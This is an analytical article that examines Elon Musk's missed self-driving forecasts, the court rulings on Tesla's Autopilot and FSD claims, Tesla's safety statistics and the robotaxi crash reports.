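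In 2024, Tesla's lawyers argued in its defence that "capability" in the product's name meant the cars would be able to drive themselves in the future, after software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). On that reading, the name was a forecast without a date, and customers had to rely on Musk's statements for one.

The ruling is strong evidence that Tesla's marketing was misleading, but it does not settle what Musk believed. The test was how a reasonable buyer would understand the marketing and whether the cars matched it, so Tesla could have failed even if everyone at the company expected to finish the software by December. The DMV's account of its decision does not mention Musk's dates.

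### What Musk told investors and Tesla told regulators

Musk's beliefs did matter in a suit that Tesla shareholders brought over what he said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. The shareholders had to show that his statements were false or misleading when he made them, and that he meant to deceive or was extremely reckless. A federal judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed the case in September 2024.

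She treated some of the statements as puffery, a legal term for promotional talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. These included remarks that the technology "appear[ed] to be on track" and would arrive "aspirationally by the end of the year". Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* mocked Musk for celebrating a ruling that reasonable investors wouldn't believe him.

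That describes only part of the ruling. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025) that American law protects forecasts if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if shareholders cannot show that the speaker knew they were false. The judge applied this protection to Musk's timelines. A statement ruled to be puffery may still have affected the share price, because the test concerns a hypothetical reasonable investor, and real investors may have been more trusting.

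In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit in December without relying on puffery. The judges counted eight statements about timelines and classed at least four as opinions. The shareholders could have challenged those opinions by showing that Musk did not hold them, but they had not alleged enough to suggest that he disbelieved his own dates.

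The shareholders also argued that Musk had a financial motive. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that he sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares during those years, and the shareholders said he needed a high share price to buy Twitter. The judges were not persuaded, because he had sold after the bad news about the technology came out, and needing cash for Twitter was an innocent explanation for the sales.

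The shareholders' best evidence was what Tesla had told the DMV. In November 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote that City Streets, the FSD feature that steers on ordinary roads, would still be a Level 2 system in its final release. Two months later, Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive more reliably than a human that year. In March 2021, the DMV asked Tesla about his talk of reaching Level 5 by the end of the year. According to the agency's notes, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, CJ Moore, replied that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality".

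The Ninth Circuit gave this evidence little weight. It reasoned that the letters could not prove earlier statements false and that City Streets was only one feature. Tesla had also told the DMV only that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", not that his timeline was impossible. He could have done that honestly, by assuming that progress would continue at the same pace. But the notes show that a senior engineer would not endorse the date, and it is hard to believe that Musk never heard such doubts.

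Tesla's dealings with regulators also raise doubts about the schedule. Its website told customers that self-driving depended on "regulatory approval", yet the buyers in LoSavio's suit produced evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California. Lin thought a trial could examine whether the wording had led customers to blame regulators for a technical delay. If Tesla had expected to have driverless cars within months, it would probably have started the paperwork, at least in its largest American market. This suggests that the people responsible for permits were not planning around Musk's dates, though he may have believed the dates himself.

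The Ninth Circuit ruled that the shareholders' complaint was too weak, without finding that Musk was sincere. American securities law normally prevents shareholders from demanding a company's internal documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and this one did not. Tesla's emails or engineering briefings could still show that Musk knew a date was unrealistic when he gave it.

Even if Musk sincerely believed that robotaxis were a year away, he could have announced it on stage because it would help to sell cars and shares. The shareholders' case depended on whether he was deceiving people, so the courts did not need to ask whether he was also promoting the company.

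## What do Musk and his defenders answer?

Neither Musk nor Tesla seems to have replied to Novak or to Gizmodo's list by name, but they and their supporters have answered the general charge that Musk's self-driving dates can't be trusted. They are right that Tesla has delivered some things, though late, and that its software has improved a great deal, but this does little to make his next date more believable.

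### "Sometimes they're not on time"

In the Autonomy Day presentation where he made his robotaxi forecast, Musk told investors that Tesla had done the things he said it would do, and that the only fair criticism was that "sometimes they're not on time" (Allan, 2019, *Elon Musk plans robotaxis from Tesla by 2020*). Gizmodo's introduction allows for this defense.

SpaceX is the best evidence for Musk's view. In 2011 it announced that its Falcon Heavy rocket would fly in 2013, and the rocket flew in February 2018. Few people hold the delay against him now, because the rocket works. Similarly, Musk said at Autonomy Day that Tesla would "probably" make a car with no steering wheel or pedals in two years, and the Cybercab went into production in April 2026, five years late.

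Other promises are still unkept. In December 2020, Musk thought the first human would reach Mars "most likely" in six years and possibly in four, according to The Independent's *Two words keep cropping up with Elon Musk's business promises*. The six-year estimate runs out this month. Tesla itself never made the coast-to-coast demonstration drive.

A promise with a date is broken if it isn't kept by then, but how much the delay matters depends on who was relying on the date. Investors who bought Tesla shares in 2019 and kept them have done very well. As Kothari notes, shareholders in November 2025 approved a pay package for Musk whose targets include a million robotaxis in operation. Musk had promised that many for 2020.

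Someone who bought a car in 2019 is worse off, because cars wear out. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, one of the five most popular shareholder questions was about upgrades for cars with Hardware 3, the computer that can't run the unsupervised software. Tesla skipped the question, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. If Tesla doesn't replace those computers before the cars are scrapped, the owners will never get what they paid for.

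Owners of newer cars are due to get unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027, but in a more limited form than Musk described. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explains that owners would add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive unsupervised only where the robotaxis already run. In October, most of those zones covered a small part of each city, and the robotaxis largely stayed off highways.

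### The boy who cried FSD

On a July 2023 earnings call, Musk called himself "the boy who cried FSD". He said that each new version of the software improves quickly and then levels off, and that he had been assuming the fast improvement would continue. This fits what Tesla told the California DMV about his "extrapolating", and it makes it easier to believe that his missed dates were honest mistakes.

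Musk seems to have had a real schedule in mind when he made his early forecasts. The Independent reports that in October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years, and in January 2016 within two. That June he said it was less than two years away and called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem". All three forecasts pointed to 2018. In November 2018 he told the journalist Kara Swisher that he expected it "next year", and after that he usually predicted it was about a year away.

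If Musk knows his dates are too early, he can correct them by adding his usual delay. He did something like this when he presented the Cybercab in October 2024. He said he tended to be optimistic about time frames and gave himself until the end of 2026 to start production, a deadline Tesla met.

More often, Musk has admitted the bias but kept the forecast. On the July 2023 call, he then repeated his forecast for that December. In March 2025 he told Tesla's staff that his predictions had "a pretty good track record". That November he conceded that Tesla had not yet solved unsupervised driving, according to AGI Friday's *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*.

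In his latest forecast, on 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised software would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). dpa-AFX's *Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying he would be "shocked" otherwise, the word he had used about "next year" in 2024. If 99% confidence is justified, about one such forecast in a hundred should fail. Musk may believe the number, but it makes almost no allowance for the bias he has admitted.

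Minutes later, an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, and Musk was more careful. He said Tesla was "a little bit slow on selling Cybercab" because the car has no controls, and he expected Tesla to keep most of the fleet. One of his reasons, that passengers mistreat taxis, would hold however good the software became. But the missing steering wheel matters only where the car can't drive itself, and he had just said it would be able to drive itself everywhere by the end of 2027.

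### "Probably", and the regulators

Musk often hedges, and a fair assessment has to account for that. If "probably" means a 60% chance, he should miss four times in ten, so one miss proves little. A long run of misses is harder to excuse, because five independent forecasts at 60% would all fail only about 1% of the time. His forecasts aren't independent, since they all rest on the same judgement of how hard driving is, and one mistake there could make them all wrong. But he made them over many years, and each miss gave him a reason to change that judgement.

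Listeners could tell very little from how confident Musk said he was. A reader quoted by CleanTechnica asked how many years to add for "fairly confident", "quite confident" and "probably". Between 2018 and 2021, Musk missed his main forecasts whether he had said "probably" or "for sure".

The condition about regulators doesn't excuse the miss, because Musk's Autonomy Day forecast included getting their approval "somewhere."

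Regulators are a better excuse in Europe, where Tesla needs permission to offer even the supervised version. Ehsan reports that nine EU countries had approved it by the third quarter of 2026. California also requires a safety driver in Tesla's robotaxis, but Lambert blames this on Tesla, which doesn't want to give the DMV the data the state demands for systems above Level 2.

In January 2026, Musk gave a different condition, saying Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data for safe unsupervised driving, up from an earlier 6 billion. Electrek reports that the fleet later reached 10 billion, and that customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with the software by late April. At that rate they would have added about 6 billion more by December, and their cars still need supervision.

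The December forecast doesn't depend on regulators, because Musk predicted that the software will work everywhere, whether or not people are allowed to use it. That makes the forecast hard for outsiders to check.

### How well the software drives

Many critics of Musk's dates like the software. CleanTechnica agrees that supervised FSD has got much better. AGI Friday, a newsletter that calls Musk's forecasts "unrelentingly wrong", finds the progress "palpable" and expects people to eventually read books in the driver's seat. The Wedbush analyst Dan Ives told investors that "this is the future" after the Austin launch in June 2025.

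Tesla has continued to improve the software since then. 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reports that Tesla has 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide. The company began releasing version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026 and says it handles key safety situations 25 times better than the previous version.

A good ride is weak evidence that a car is safe. On the day Ives was impressed, another passenger filmed his robotaxi entering a lane meant for oncoming traffic, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*. Three weeks later, the Tesla enthusiast Joe Tegtmeyer called his ride "almost perfect", although the safety monitor had stopped the car at a railway crossing as a train approached.

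Hetzner (2025), in *'Elon is gambling'*, reports that drivers using the software at that time had to take over for safety, known as a critical disengagement, about every 340 miles. The figure, now well out of date, comes from the FSD Community Tracker, a crowd-sourced record that Musk had cited as proof of progress. At that rate, someone taking ten-mile trips would have a critical disengagement about once every 34 trips, and would probably be impressed with the software.

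AGI Friday measures the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, where one at-fault accident every 100,000 miles scores 5 and one every million miles scores 6. Around the start of 2026, it roughly estimated that Tesla's robotaxis scored about 5, human drivers at best 5.7 and Waymo between 6 and 6.3. A car that scores 5 has ten times as many at-fault accidents as one that scores 6, but a passenger would struggle to notice the difference. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into self-driving a "false summit". Waymo is a competitor, but AGI Friday's estimates show how a car could seem nearly finished and still be some way from safe.

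Tesla claims that cars using supervised FSD have one-ninth as many major crashes as the American average, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). But the average American car is more than 12 years old, and many older cars lack automatic braking. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman concluded that similar claims Tesla made in November 2025 did not stand up to scrutiny. Reuters found in May 2026 that Tesla's statistics were inflated about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*.

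Tesla itself calls a comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct and statistically valid one. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, cars using FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. That is between 1.7 and 3.2 times fewer, far short of nine times. It would still be a large benefit, but it comes from the software and an attentive driver together, so the comparison can't show how often the software would crash alone.

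Seven former Tesla data labellers who trained the software told Reuters that they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, according to Carrier Management (2026). "We have all seen it fail," one said. Their work probably showed them many failures and few uneventful trips, so they may underrate FSD.

### The robotaxi crash reports

The robotaxis are a better test, because nobody sits behind the wheel. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that in July, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" in the service's unsupervised miles up to then. By December, Tesla was reporting that its service had caused no injuries and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October.

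Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, gives a less flattering account based on crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. It counts 24 driverless crashes through September, at least six of them before Elluswamy spoke. One of the 24 put someone in hospital.

Tesla's figure of zero may cover only injuries its cars caused, or only crashes in passenger service. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of those eight crashes happened in driverless service, at about 5 miles an hour or less, and that both crashes with injuries happened in tests with a driver on board.

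By the end of September, the robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor inside, crashing about once every 80,000 miles. American drivers average about 500,000 miles per crash, but that figure counts only crashes reported to the police. Tesla cites government estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, go unreported. Adjusting for this lowers the human average to roughly 225,000 miles per crash, so the robotaxis' crash rate is still nearly three times as high.

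This doesn't prove that they drive worse than people, because they work on city streets, where crashes are more common, and other drivers will have caused some of the collisions. But the reports don't show the ninefold advantage that Tesla claims for the supervised version.

Motorhead also argues that the robotaxis are becoming less safe, but its own figures suggest they are becoming safer. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster. The cars crashed roughly once every 50,000 miles through July and once every 100,000 miles in the next two months. With so few crashes, some of that improvement could be luck.

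Motorhead's findings about remote control are more worrying. In five robotaxi crashes, three of them since 22 January, a remote operator was driving the car, so a Tesla that looks driverless may have a human driver for part of the trip. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed on its own. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include no case of a remote operator driving.

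Tesla's supporters make a stronger argument when they cite how fast the service has grown. Kothari points out that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla announced the same total less than 18 months after its first paid rides. Even if Tesla's figure includes supervised miles, the comparison is reasonable, because Waymo's early cars had test drivers too.

### Do impossible deadlines speed up the work?

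Musk's dates may also be a way to make engineers work faster. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Tom Mueller, who led engine development at SpaceX in its early years, said engineers will make an extra effort to meet an aggressive deadline if they think they might manage it. But he said a deadline they know to be impossible demoralises them, and he considered setting such deadlines Musk's biggest weakness.

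Mueller was talking about rockets, but the Austin launch is a useful case at Tesla. Elias Martinez, an early FSD tester who hosts the Community Tracker, told Hetzner that Tesla had cared more about meeting Musk's June date than about perfecting the software, though he was judging from outside the company. The deadline may well have got the service onto the road sooner, but Tesla met it by keeping an employee in each car.

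Even if tight deadlines work, Musk could set them inside Tesla without announcing them to customers. A public date might add pressure, because missing it is embarrassing, but then people who buy FSD because of that date are spending money based on a target meant to motivate Tesla's staff.

Musk also makes a moral argument for speed. According to 新浪汽车, he said at the December meeting that safer assisted driving could eventually save close to a million lives a year. If he is even partly right, finishing a year earlier would save many lives. But Tesla could still hurry without telling customers that the software will be ready next year.
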